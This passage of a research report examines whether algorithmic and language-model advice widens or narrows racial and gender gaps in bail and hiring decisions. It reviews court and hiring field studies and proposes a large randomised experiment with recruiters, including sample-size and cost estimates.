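If k is 0.2 and a is 1.5, a gap of 10 points grows to 11 after one round and about 16 after five. If a is 0.5, the gap shrinks to about 6 after five. The loop therefore makes bias worse only if each new model exaggerates the bias in its training data.

The classifier in the face experiment exaggerated the human bias about fivefold, but it did not do so when its training answers were mostly accurate. Chatbot developers also change their models' biases through further training, which the hiring tests showed can remove a racial gap. If much of the training text comes from people who never used the previous model, that model will have less influence.

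Glickman and Sharot completed only one round of the loop and did not train a second classifier on the answers of people who had worked with the first.

A feedback loop could form more easily inside one company than through a public chatbot. If an employer regularly retrained a screening tool on the latest choices of recruiters who used it every day, nearly all the new training data would come from decisions the tool had influenced. A public chatbot is trained on a much wider range of material, and most hiring decisions never appear in public text.

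Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that language models had influenced people's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 179 questions, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions, but they had also moved towards the actual outcomes. After allowing for this, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

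This is weak evidence against a loop. The later forecasts could date from just two months after the launch, and Spiro estimated the models' influence with GPT-4o and other models that didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to ignore them.

In Spiro's other comparison, the crowd's errors across five topics resembled the models' errors even before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few for a precise estimate. But models learn from human writing, so some resemblance is likely even if nobody has ever taken a model's advice, and resemblance alone doesn't show that such a loop exists.

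## Real decisions made with algorithmic advice in courts and hiring

Judges and large employers have used algorithmic advice for years, so researchers can use their records to study its effects outside short experiments. Nearly all of this evidence concerns older scoring systems, which turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a number or a recommendation. In the field studies discussed here, no judge, recruiter, lender or caseworker received advice from a language model.

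Some of the evidence on scoring formulas should carry over to language models. A judge can ignore advice from either kind of system, or follow it more readily for some defendants than for others. But the effects may differ in size. A scoring formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, and those facts often exclude race and gender. A language model can process a whole police report, so a name in the report can affect its recommendation, and it can generate a fluent argument for that recommendation.

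### A risk score that the judge saw in half the cases

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. Developers study past cases and assign points to facts that predicted these outcomes, such as earlier convictions. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score, uses a person's age and criminal record but not race or gender. Another formula turns its results into a recommendation of either cash bail, where the person must deposit money to go free, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

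Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they believe is the first randomised trial of such a score in a working court. Court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The trial ran for 30 months, and the published results cover 1,891 people from the first 12 months.

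In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that seeing the score moved the judge's decisions slightly toward its recommendations. When the score recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases after seeing the score and 43% otherwise. When the score recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash in 11% of cases after seeing it and 15% otherwise. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the judge chose a signature bond in 74% of all cases with the score and 75% without it.

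The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. The reliance rule then gives

0.755 = (1 − w) × 0.699 + w × 1, so w = 0.19.

Given the sampling error that Ben-Michael and colleagues report, w could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.31, compared with estimates of 0.67 to 0.81 in the American résumé experiment. The judge had more information than the online workers, including a police officer's sworn account and sometimes details from the lawyers about the person's job and family. The judge was also accountable for the decision. Either difference might explain the lower w, and the trial can't separate them, but its result is a good reason not to assume that professionals follow advice as closely as online workers choosing between near-identical résumés.

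The judge would probably have made worse decisions by following the score more closely. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white people. Showing the judge the score had no significant effect on accuracy. Even a rule that showed it only when it seemed most useful would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

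#### Results by race and gender

The table uses the case counts that Imai and colleagues published.

| People arrested | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |
| Non-white women | 17 of 81 (21%) | 6 of 73 (8%) |
| White women | 24 of 115 (21%) | 27 of 131 (21%) |

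Among men, the racial gap was 4.5 percentage points without the score and 3.3 with it. Imai and colleagues also compared men with similar estimated risks and again found no significant effect on the racial gap. But by a rough calculation from the counts, the change in the gap has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the trial could have missed an effect large enough to triple the original gap.

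The gender gap grew from about 5 points to 12, in the direction the judge already leaned. If real, this would be reinforcement, but the margin of error is again about nine points. Imai and colleagues found a statistically significant widening for some risk groups when they used new violent crime as the outcome, but few of the women committed such crimes, so that estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Almost all the fall in cash bail for women came from non-white women, a group that Imai and colleagues considered too small to analyse separately.

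The version Ben-Michael and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in September 2025 still uses the interim data. Results from all 30 months should narrow these margins.

### Nobody sees what a detained person would have done

The table compares everyone arrested. A better comparison would include only people who would have stayed out of trouble if released, since they are the ones who deserve release. But a court can't identify them all, because it never learns how the people it detained would have behaved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

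The missing outcomes can make a large difference. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 people from one group, and 48 of those released commit no crimes. If all 40 detained people would have committed crimes, the judge released everyone who deserved release. If none of the 40 would have, the judge released only 48 of the 88 people who deserved it, or 55%. The court's records fit both possibilities. Employers have the same problem, because they never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

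Randomisation solves part of this problem. In Dane County, the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be about the same in odd-numbered and even-numbered cases. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. If the score increases the share of people who get a signature bond and commit no new crime, it must reduce the share who get unnecessary cash bail by the same amount.

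In the counts from Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge decided without the score. With the score, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although chance could easily explain a change that small. Calculating this change doesn't require knowing how common unnecessary bail was to begin with. Researchers can repeat the calculation for each racial group to learn whether advice reduced unnecessary bail more for one group than for another.

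Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used a different method to study release decisions in New York City, where the assignment of judges to cases is close to random. Some judges release many more people than others, and the researchers used these differences to help estimate how the average white or Black defendant would behave if released. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in the risk of misconduct. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. The study did not measure how algorithmic advice affected the gap.

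### The same recommendation, followed less for Black defendants

A 2011 change in Kentucky shows how advice can create a racial gap even when everyone with the same score gets the same recommendation. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against requiring money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used 142,089 cases to compare the change after the law for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation.

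| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Increase due to the recommendation | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Implied reliance | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The last row shows the increase divided by the share of defendants who were not already getting lenient bail. It is approximate because the starting rates include some high-risk cases.

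Both groups benefited, but white defendants benefited almost twice as much. Before the law, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. In this report's terms, this is introduced bias caused by unequal reliance.

Differences between judges explain most of the racial gap in the law's effect. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, whatever the defendant's race. For every 10-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response was about 4 points smaller.

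In an invented example, one judge sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and raises the rate of lenient bail from 30% to 50% for both groups. Another sees 500 of each and raises it from 30% to 35% for both. Neither judge treats the races differently, but the combined rate is now 45% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants.

It is unclear why these judges responded less. They may have had more experience, worse results from earlier releases, or more to fear from voters if someone they released committed a crime. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. Some gap would have remained even if judges had always followed the recommendation, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, but it would have been 3.3 points.

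A language model could produce the same pattern if, for example, loan officers in mostly white areas followed its generous advice and those elsewhere ignored it. Auditing the model or any single loan officer would not reveal the problem, nor would a laboratory experiment in which every participant judged the same mix of people.

#### How much of this was the recommendation?

Kentucky's law was not a randomised trial, and it also required judges to consider the risk ratings. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases, and attributes most of the increase in lenient bail to the recommendation itself. The revised abstract doesn't mention race, so the racial results come from the 2024 version.

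The recommendation affected judges' decisions even when it gave them no new information. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors, although any judge could see that they were low-risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation lets judges share the blame if someone they release is arrested again. A chatbot that a judge consulted privately would probably protect the judge from blame less than a recommendation written into state law. An employer's official screening tool might protect recruiters a good deal, because a recruiter who follows it can say that they followed company policy.

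### Language models predicting reoffending

Researchers have tested language models on decisions like these, but without showing the models' answers to judges. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) used records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to ask GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo whether each would commit another crime within two years. They compared the answers with arrest records, with COMPAS (a commercial risk score) and with the majority vote of 20 online workers who had judged each defendant in an earlier study.

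The models were no more accurate than the online workers or COMPAS. They came within two percentage points of COMPAS on average, even though nobody had built them for the task. Their answers were much closer to the workers' than to the score's:

| Compared | Share of identical predictions |
|---|---|
| Language models and online workers | 83% to 87% |
| Online workers and COMPAS | 69% |
| Language models and COMPAS | 60% to 67% |

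This resembles the headline experiment, where models shared people's bias. Advice that matches people's own judgments this often can change few of their decisions. If a model's advice differs from a person's judgment in 15% of cases and the person gives it half the weight, it changes about 7.5% of decisions.

Those changes could still mainly affect one group. The models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, while the workers' predictions were close to the actual rate. The models overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants, then white, then Black defendants. A person who followed the models would probably have become harsher overall, and harshest towards Hispanic defendants relative to how often they actually reoffended. Arrest records are also a flawed measure of crime, since they depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

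Adding a photograph of a face changed the models' predictions, but a blank placeholder image had much the same effect, so some of the changes had nothing to do with the defendant. Telling the models to ignore race and other protected characteristics often helped GPT-4o but made Llama 3.2 less accurate in almost every test, because it then rarely predicted reoffending. A court that added such an instruction without testing it could get worse advice.

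In a related test on the Dane County cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the same facts that the risk score used and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, both overall and in every racial and gender group they examined. The judge had an advantage in this comparison because he or she also had the police account and could hear from the lawyers.

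These results are mostly of historical interest because all of the models date from 2024, and current ones may be considerably more accurate. A more capable model would still have the missing-outcome problem if its developers trained or tested it on court records, because those records show only how the people whom judges released went on to behave.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of algorithmic advice in hiring, also concerns an older kind of system. It uses records from Pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT.

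Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each employer, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who played like the staff. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because employers had too many applications to review by hand.

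#### The four-fifths rule

American regulators use a test to decide whether a selection process deserves investigation. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result is below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation, they say the process has adverse impact.

Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the interview rates is 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70, so the process fails the four-fifths rule. With 42 interviews for group B, the ratio would be 0.84 and the process would pass. Failing doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the method may serve a legitimate business need.

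The rule uses the ratio between selection rates, whereas the gaps discussed so far are differences in percentage points. Selection rates of 10% and 7% fail the rule with a gap of three points, while rates of 90% and 75% pass with a gap of fifteen. The rates are also calculated from all applicants rather than only the qualified ones.

The result can depend on which jobs go into the calculation. For example, two jobs might each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. One employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the other does the reverse. Both jobs fail, with a ratio of 0.67, but the combined selection rate is 50% for both groups.

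This happened on a smaller scale at Pymetrics. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, some failed:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
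| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The percentages in the first row already account for the failures expected by chance when testing hundreds of positions. They cover only positions where at least 30 applicants stated their race, and most applicants did not. The games did not explicitly include demographic information, and Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model it built. Leaving race out of a system's inputs is therefore a weak guarantee that its recommendations will be even across racial groups.

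#### Rejected everywhere

Of the 555 models, 42 served more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score from both, so if one rejected them, the other would too. Few applicants were in this position, but different Pymetrics models also tended to reject the same people. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.42⁴).

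Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the earlier field experiment, in which researchers sent invented applications to large American employers. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if employers decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the invented applicants sought only entry-level jobs and some of the employers probably used algorithms too.

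In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 recommended each one. But applicants would need to try about 25 suitable positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. The ten chat models described earlier also tended to reject the same candidates, so employers that rely on language models could create a similar problem.

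#### What is missing without a human-only comparison

The study measures the model gap on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment could. It can't show whether the tool reinforced human bias, because nobody knows whom the employers would have chosen without the tool.

Overall, the models' gap between White and Black applicants was 5.8 points. If employers gave the recommendations a weight of 0.9, the tool would have reduced a 10-point gap in recruiters' own decisions to about 6 points, but increased a 2-point gap to more than 5. The Pymetrics records would look the same in both cases.

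Comparing the Pymetrics results with the field experiment on invented applications doesn't show that the software was more biased than people. Bommasani and colleagues note that the experiment found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, compared with the 10.6% of Pymetrics positions that had adverse impact. But the invented applicants had equivalent qualifications, while the real ones may have differed in ways that mattered for the job. The Pymetrics study has no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of whether success at the games predicts success at work.

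The employers' final decisions are also missing. When recruiters chose among the recommended applicants, they could have widened the gap or narrowed it, as the Danish recruiters did with their program's list. Reviewing every application by hand would be impractical when a position attracts 2,404 on average, but an employer could have people review a random sample without seeing the recommendations, much as the Dane County court withheld the score in half its cases.

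## A study that would settle the question

An employer could run much of the experiment it needs by reviewing a random sample of applications without its tool's recommendations. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) came closest to running such an experiment in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* They asked 507 people in the American technology industry, most with hiring experience, to rate real applicants for a web developer job from 0 to 100. The evaluators knew that their ratings would help decide who was hired. Some saw only the application, some also saw a score from a commercial AI tool, and others saw the application with no name or score.

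Evaluators who saw names but no score rated men 2.9 points higher than women. With the AI score, the gap was 1.1 points, and without names it was close to zero. The tool rated women about two points higher than men. Its scores were low, and seeing them lowered evaluators' average rating from 73 to 56, which implies a reliance of about 0.4. With that reliance, the reliance rule predicts a gap of 0.9 points, close to the actual 1.1.

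The narrowing could still be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published regressions puts it at 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about four points. The evidence was stronger among the highest-rated applicants. The tool also predates ChatGPT, so the experiment shows how to run such a test but is weak evidence about current language models.

### Recruiters, résumés and three kinds of advice

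A better study would use working recruiters, a current language model and many more decisions. It could start with real résumés from past applicants who agree to their use. Researchers would make two versions of each résumé, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name, and show each recruiter only one of the two, chosen at random.

The résumés must suit the jobs that the recruiters fill. *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019) describes a replication that went wrong because employers immediately rejected many of the invented candidates for having the wrong degree subject. Those résumés revealed almost nothing about the employers' other preferences.

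A study that varies only names may also understate a gap. In the salary audit described earlier, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gender gap in the cases where Keita and colleagues could detect an effect from them. Researchers could vary only the name in half the résumés and add other markers, such as membership of a student association, in the rest.

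Each recruiter would judge 40 résumés, deciding whether to invite each applicant to an interview. Researchers would randomly assign recruiters to one of three conditions:

1. No advice.
2. The live model's advice, with its usual wording and explanations.
3. Adjusted advice, with the model's group gap removed.

To produce the adjusted advice, researchers would run both versions of a résumé through the model and pick one of the two answers at random. They would remove any clue to race from the explanation, then show that answer with both versions. The model would then recommend equally qualified Black and White applicants at the same rate. Its overall approval rate would stay about the same, so the second and third conditions would differ mainly in the racial gap in the model's recommendations.

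| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Live advice against no advice | The full effect of the model as people would use it |
| Adjusted advice against no advice | The effect of advice that has no gap of its own |
| Live advice against adjusted advice | The effect of the model's gap |

Suppose the gap is 3 points without advice and 6 with the live model's advice. If the gap falls to 2 with adjusted advice, the model's own gap is the problem and removing that should help. If it only falls to 5, most of the widening comes from how recruiters use the advice, and a fairer model would do little to reduce it.

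Assigning each recruiter to one condition is less common than having each recruiter work both with and without the model's advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed trials of algorithmic advice and found that, of the 52 that randomised individual decisions, 46 interleaved assisted and unassisted ones. Mixing the conditions is efficient, but a recruiter who has picked up the model's preferences may apply them to the next résumé they judge without advice. The measured difference between the conditions would then be too small.

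#### Who was qualified?

Assigning names to applicants at random is enough to measure unequal treatment, but not to tell whether advice improves decisions, or whether recruiters follow biased advice when it favours a clearly worse applicant. The American résumé experiment left this second question open. The study therefore needs strong, borderline and weak applicants, and a measure of their quality that doesn't depend on the recruiters.

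Giving every applicant a work test would avoid the missing-outcome problem, because researchers would have a result even for people no employer hired. Researchers could also use applicants' later careers as a second measure. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assess the same interviews, then looked up the applicants' careers 12 months later. The AI scores generally predicted employment success at least twice as well as the recruiters' assessments. But an applicant's career also depends on other employers, who may discriminate, so the work test should be the main measure.

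#### Reliance, and a round without advice

Researchers should estimate reliance separately for each group. In this invented example, the model's gap is the same as the recruiters':

| Applicants | Invited without advice | Recommended by the model | Invited with advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29% | 35% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Black | 26% | 32% | 28% | 0.33 |

If recruiters relied on the model equally for both groups, the gap would stay at 3 points. Here it grows to 5 because they follow the model's more generous advice more readily for White applicants. In the web developer experiment, women were somewhat more likely than men to receive a rating below their AI score. Avery and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so the result is only suggestive, but a larger study should look for the same pattern.

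For a random quarter of the résumés, recruiters could also record a decision before seeing the advice. This would show how often individuals change their minds. Asking for this first decision on every résumé would be a mistake, because committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it.

Two weeks later, all the recruiters would judge new résumés without advice. If the gap remained wider among those who had used the live model than among those who had never had advice, the effect would have outlasted the advice. This follow-up could detect only large effects. If advice widened the gap by 3 points and 1.2 points of that remained, the study would need more than 170,000 decisions to detect the remaining effect reliably.

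### Why separate tests of the model and the people fall short

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits leave out the recruiters who use them. Researchers could also study recruiters working without a model, but even with both results, as in the headline experiment, they would have to guess how much recruiters rely on the model. Observing recruiters who already use a tool doesn't solve this if they choose when to use it, as they did in Kaya and Bogers's Danish study.

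Theory also gives reason to doubt that the gap between groups in a model's output predicts the gap in people's final decisions. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows that removing group information from a prediction can leave a wider gap in people's decisions than including it would.

Suppose a recruiter believes that, among applicants with a certain background, men would score 70 on a work test and women 60. In fact, men average 66 and women 64. A group-blind model predicts 65 for everyone. This matches the overall average the recruiter already expected, so they have no reason to change their mind about the difference between men and women, and they still rate men at 70 and women at 60. A model that predicts separately for each group gives 66 and 64, which contradicts the recruiter's belief. If the recruiter gives these predictions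 half the weight, the ratings become 68 and 62.

| Who decides | Gap with group-blind prediction | Gap with group-specific prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 2 |
| Recruiter with the model's prediction | 10 | 6 |

The group-blind model looks fairer in an audit but leads to the larger gap in practice.

In the mathematical version, the person wants to be accurate and updates their beliefs rationally. They believe that the gap is δ, while the true gap is Δ, which is smaller. In the simplest case, they are equally unsure about both groups. With group-blind predictions the average gap in their decisions stays at δ. With group-specific predictions it becomes

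(1 − w) × δ + w × Δ, where w = nτ² ÷ (nτ² + 2σ²).

Here n is the number of past cases behind the prediction (half from each group), τ² measures how unsure the person is about each group's average, and σ² measures how much individuals vary. This is the reliance rule again, and w grows as the model learns from more cases. With enough cases, the person's gap approaches the true one.

Group-blind advice can even widen the gap between a recruiter's estimates for men and women. Suppose the recruiter is almost certain that men average 70 and thinks women average 60 but is unsure, and the model predicts 60 for everyone. If half the applicants are women, the recruiter can reconcile the prediction with their belief about men only by concluding that women average about 50, which doubles the gap from 10 to 20.

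The reliance rule makes a different prediction for advice with no gap between groups. If recruiters average this advice with their own judgement, the gap in their decisions should narrow. But if they treat it as information about a typical applicant and then adjust for group, the gap may not narrow at all. The adjusted-advice condition would test which description fits recruiters better.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants predicted people's scores on a maths test. Participants saw the average score of other test-takers, calculated for men and women either together or separately. In results weighted to match the test-takers as a whole, participants who saw combined averages predicted higher scores for men, although women had scored higher. The predictions of participants who saw separate averages did not differ detectably between men and women.

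This only partly fits the theory. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants given combined averages already rated them about equally, and separate averages led participants to rate women higher. Participants seem to have misunderstood how education related to maths scores among men and women, rather than simply thinking less of women. The results were also preliminary.

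The argument has limits in hiring. A recruiter who prefers to work with men won't change their mind because women score well. Group-specific predictions can also spread bias if the model learned from unfair performance ratings, and the law may forbid employers to use race or gender in predictions. So although the theory only weakly supports adding race to a hiring model, it strongly supports testing recruiters and the model together.

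### How many decisions would it take?

Suppose recruiters working alone invite 29% of White applicants and 26% of Black applicants, or 27.5% on average, and the researchers want to detect a widening of the gap by 3 points. They need to compare four rates, one for each group with and without advice. If each rate is based on n decisions, the standard error of the change in the gap is

√(4 × 0.275 × 0.725 ÷ n).

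To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true change must be about 2.8 times this standard error. Therefore

n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.275 × 0.725 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 6,900.

The comparison needs about 28,000 decisions, or 42,000 with the adjusted-advice condition. Detecting a 10-point change would take only 625 decisions for each rate, or 2,500 for the comparison.

A change in a gap is much harder to measure than the gap itself. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, in a balanced study, the standard error of the change is twice that of the gap. Detecting a change as large as the gap therefore takes four times as much data, and detecting a change half that size takes sixteen times as much.

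Most existing trials are too small to settle the question. In the review of algorithmic-advice trials, the medians were 89 decision-makers per trial and 28 decisions per person. A trial of that size would have about 2,500 decisions, enough to detect a 10-point change but not a 3-point one.

#### Forty decisions by one recruiter

Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than decisions by different people. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a medical experiment, planned for correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 between decisions by the same person. Even at 0.1, a study with 40 decisions per person would need 4.9 times as many decisions to measure an average approval rate as a study with independent decisions.

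The problem is smaller here because each recruiter would judge equal numbers of Black and White applicants. A generous recruiter invites more people from both groups, which has little effect on the gap. The number of extra decisions needed depends on how much the gap varies between recruiters. If its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the study needs about 13% more decisions. At 10 points it needs 50% more, which raises the total for all three conditions from 42,000 to about 63,000.

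Researchers could reduce the sample they need by comparing decisions about the same résumé across conditions. If differences between résumés explained half the variation in decisions, this would roughly halve the sample size calculated before allowing for differences between recruiters.

### What would count as reinforcement?

The researchers should decide how to interpret a change that isn't statistically significant before they see any results. The true change could be close to zero, or the estimate could be too uncertain to tell, and these should lead to different conclusions.

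*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) describes a method for telling whether a change is a meaningful increase, a meaningful decrease or too small to matter. Researchers first choose a margin within which they would treat a change as negligible. They then check whether the plausible range for the change lies above the margin, below it or inside it. The table uses a margin of 2 percentage points. Positive numbers mean that advice widened the gap in the direction people already leaned.

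| Verdict | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Whole 95% interval above +2 | +4.0 (2.7 to 5.3) |
| Reduction | Whole 95% interval below −2 | −3.8 (−5.1 to −2.5) |
| Preserved bias | Whole 90% interval between −2 and +2 | +0.5 (−0.6 to 1.6) |
| No verdict | Anything else | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.3) |

The first two verdicts need the wider interval because the study could wrongly report a large change in either direction. In the last example, advice almost certainly widened the gap, but the study couldn't establish whether the increase was large enough to matter. The researchers should report both findings.

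To conclude that a model reinforced or preserved bias, researchers also need evidence that people showed a gap when they decided alone. If they showed none, a gap that appears with the model's help is introduced bias. If the model's help reverses the original gap, the researchers should report the size of the new one, since a large bias against the other group is hardly an improvement.

Researchers should also decide in advance which group they expect people to favour, using earlier evidence such as the field experiments with invented applicants. If they used their own no-advice results instead, chance might have made the gap between the groups look unusually large. The gap with advice would then probably be smaller even if the advice did nothing, and the study would appear to show that advice had reduced it.

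#### Choosing the margin

A margin of 3 points would make the study cheaper, but the racial gap in the large American field experiment was only about 2 points. Advice could more than double such a gap and still count as having no meaningful effect. A margin of 1 point would be more convincing but is probably unaffordable:

| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | Decisions for each rate | Total for one comparison |
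|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point change | 625 | 2,500 |
| Detect a 3-point change | 6,900 | 28,000 |
| Show that the change is within 3 points | 7,600 | 30,000 |
| Show that the change is within 2 points | 17,100 | 68,000 |
| Show that the change is within 1 point | 68,300 | 273,000 |

The last three rows assume that advice has no effect on the gap. Two points seems a reasonable compromise, although it would miss a change that nearly doubled a 2-point gap. With 28,000 decisions, the study would have less than a one-in-five chance of confirming that harmless advice was harmless by this standard. It could reliably find reinforcement only if advice widened the gap by about 5 points, or about 4 points with 68,000 decisions.

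If the first results were inconclusive, the researchers could collect more data, as long as they had planned for this and used stricter thresholds to account for checking the results more than once.

### Ethics, cost and recruiters who know they are watched

A study that gives recruiters biased advice about real applicants could keep someone from getting a job. Sending employers invented applications, as the field experiments did, avoids this but wastes the employers' time without their consent. Kessler and colleagues avoided both problems by telling employers that the résumés were hypothetical. They rewarded the employers with the résumés of ten real job seekers who matched the preferences they had shown. Careless answers would produce worse matches, so the employers had a reason to answer carefully. The researchers ignored preferences about race and gender when choosing the real candidates,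 so the job seekers didn't suffer from the employers' biases.

Applicants would still be at some risk if recruiters carried the model's bias back to their normal work. Researchers could limit this risk by using a model that recruiters might already use, without making it more biased, and by explaining the results to the recruiters right after the final round. Explaining them earlier would protect applicants sooner but spoil the test of whether the effect lasts.

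The cost depends on how long recruiters spend on each résumé. In the study by Kessler and colleagues, employers took a median of 30 minutes to rate 40 résumés, or about 45 seconds each. Avery and colleagues paid $20 for a 20-minute task with four applications, which is $60 an hour and five minutes per application. At that hourly rate, 42,000 decisions would cost about $31,000 at 45 seconds each and about $210,000 at five minutes each. The version with a 2-point margin and all three conditions would need about 102,000 decisions and cost roughly $77,000 to $510,000. The study would also need 1,000 to 2,600 working recruiters, who might be harder to find than to pay.

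Recruiters who know that researchers are watching may hide their biases, which could reverse the result even though researchers would be watching in every condition. Suppose recruiters normally have a gap of 6 points, the model has a gap of 4 and reliance is 0.5. The advice narrows the recruiters' gap to 5. But if being watched reduces their own gap to 2, the same advice widens it to 3.

Kessler and colleagues reduced the problem by presenting their study mainly as a new tool for finding candidates, while mentioning that they would use anonymous responses for research. They also varied grades, degree subjects, work experience and skills along with race and gender, so no single characteristic stood out. Still, more than 90% of the employers in the study said they sought racial and gender diversity, and a recruiter with that goal may be especially careful in a study.

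The best check would be a smaller trial at a real employer, which could withhold the model's advice on a random share of ordinary applications. Researchers couldn't change the applicants' names, but random assignment would make the two groups of applicants similar. If advice changed the gap by a similar amount in both studies, the main result would be less likely to be due to participants being watched.

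### Changes for medicine, lending and headlines

In medicine, a panel of specialists could set the correct treatment for each case and exclude cases where race or sex should affect it. Doctors should describe the patients to the model themselves, so that the study captures any bias in their descriptions. The main obstacle is recruiting enough doctors. Participants in the sepsis experiment each judged four cases, and at that rate 28,000 decisions would need 7,000 clinicians. A hospital trial could collect decisions during normal work, but it would need rules for stopping if patients in any group did worse.

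For lending, the outcome would be repayment. To learn whether people it normally rejects would repay, a lender might have to approve a small random share of those just below its usual standard and accept some losses. Interest rates and loan sizes matter too, since two approved applicants can get very different terms. Gao and colleagues cite credit research in which machine learning made predictions more accurate but widened disparities between racial groups, so the study should report accuracy and disparities separately.

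Swapping names may also not be enough, because an address or a work history can indicate race. Hiding such details from the model wouldn't necessarily help. Gillis and colleagues expect that hiding close substitutes for group membership could have the same effect as hiding the group itself.

Swapping the groups in a headline changes the correct answer, so researchers would need to compare the groups on how often moderators wrongly remove true headlines that favour them and wrongly leave up false ones. The researchers should supply the articles and use a realistic share of false stories. Moderators make many quick decisions, so this would probably be the easiest of the four studies to run at full size, but its results would be the least informative about hiring or medicine.

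### How many domains and models?

One study of recruiters using one model could settle whether that model reinforces those recruiters' bias. Testing the general claim would require several models and several kinds of decision, because the effect may vary between them. If the true change in the gap varied between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need about nine settings to reliably detect an average widening of 3 points, even if every study had 28,000 decisions.

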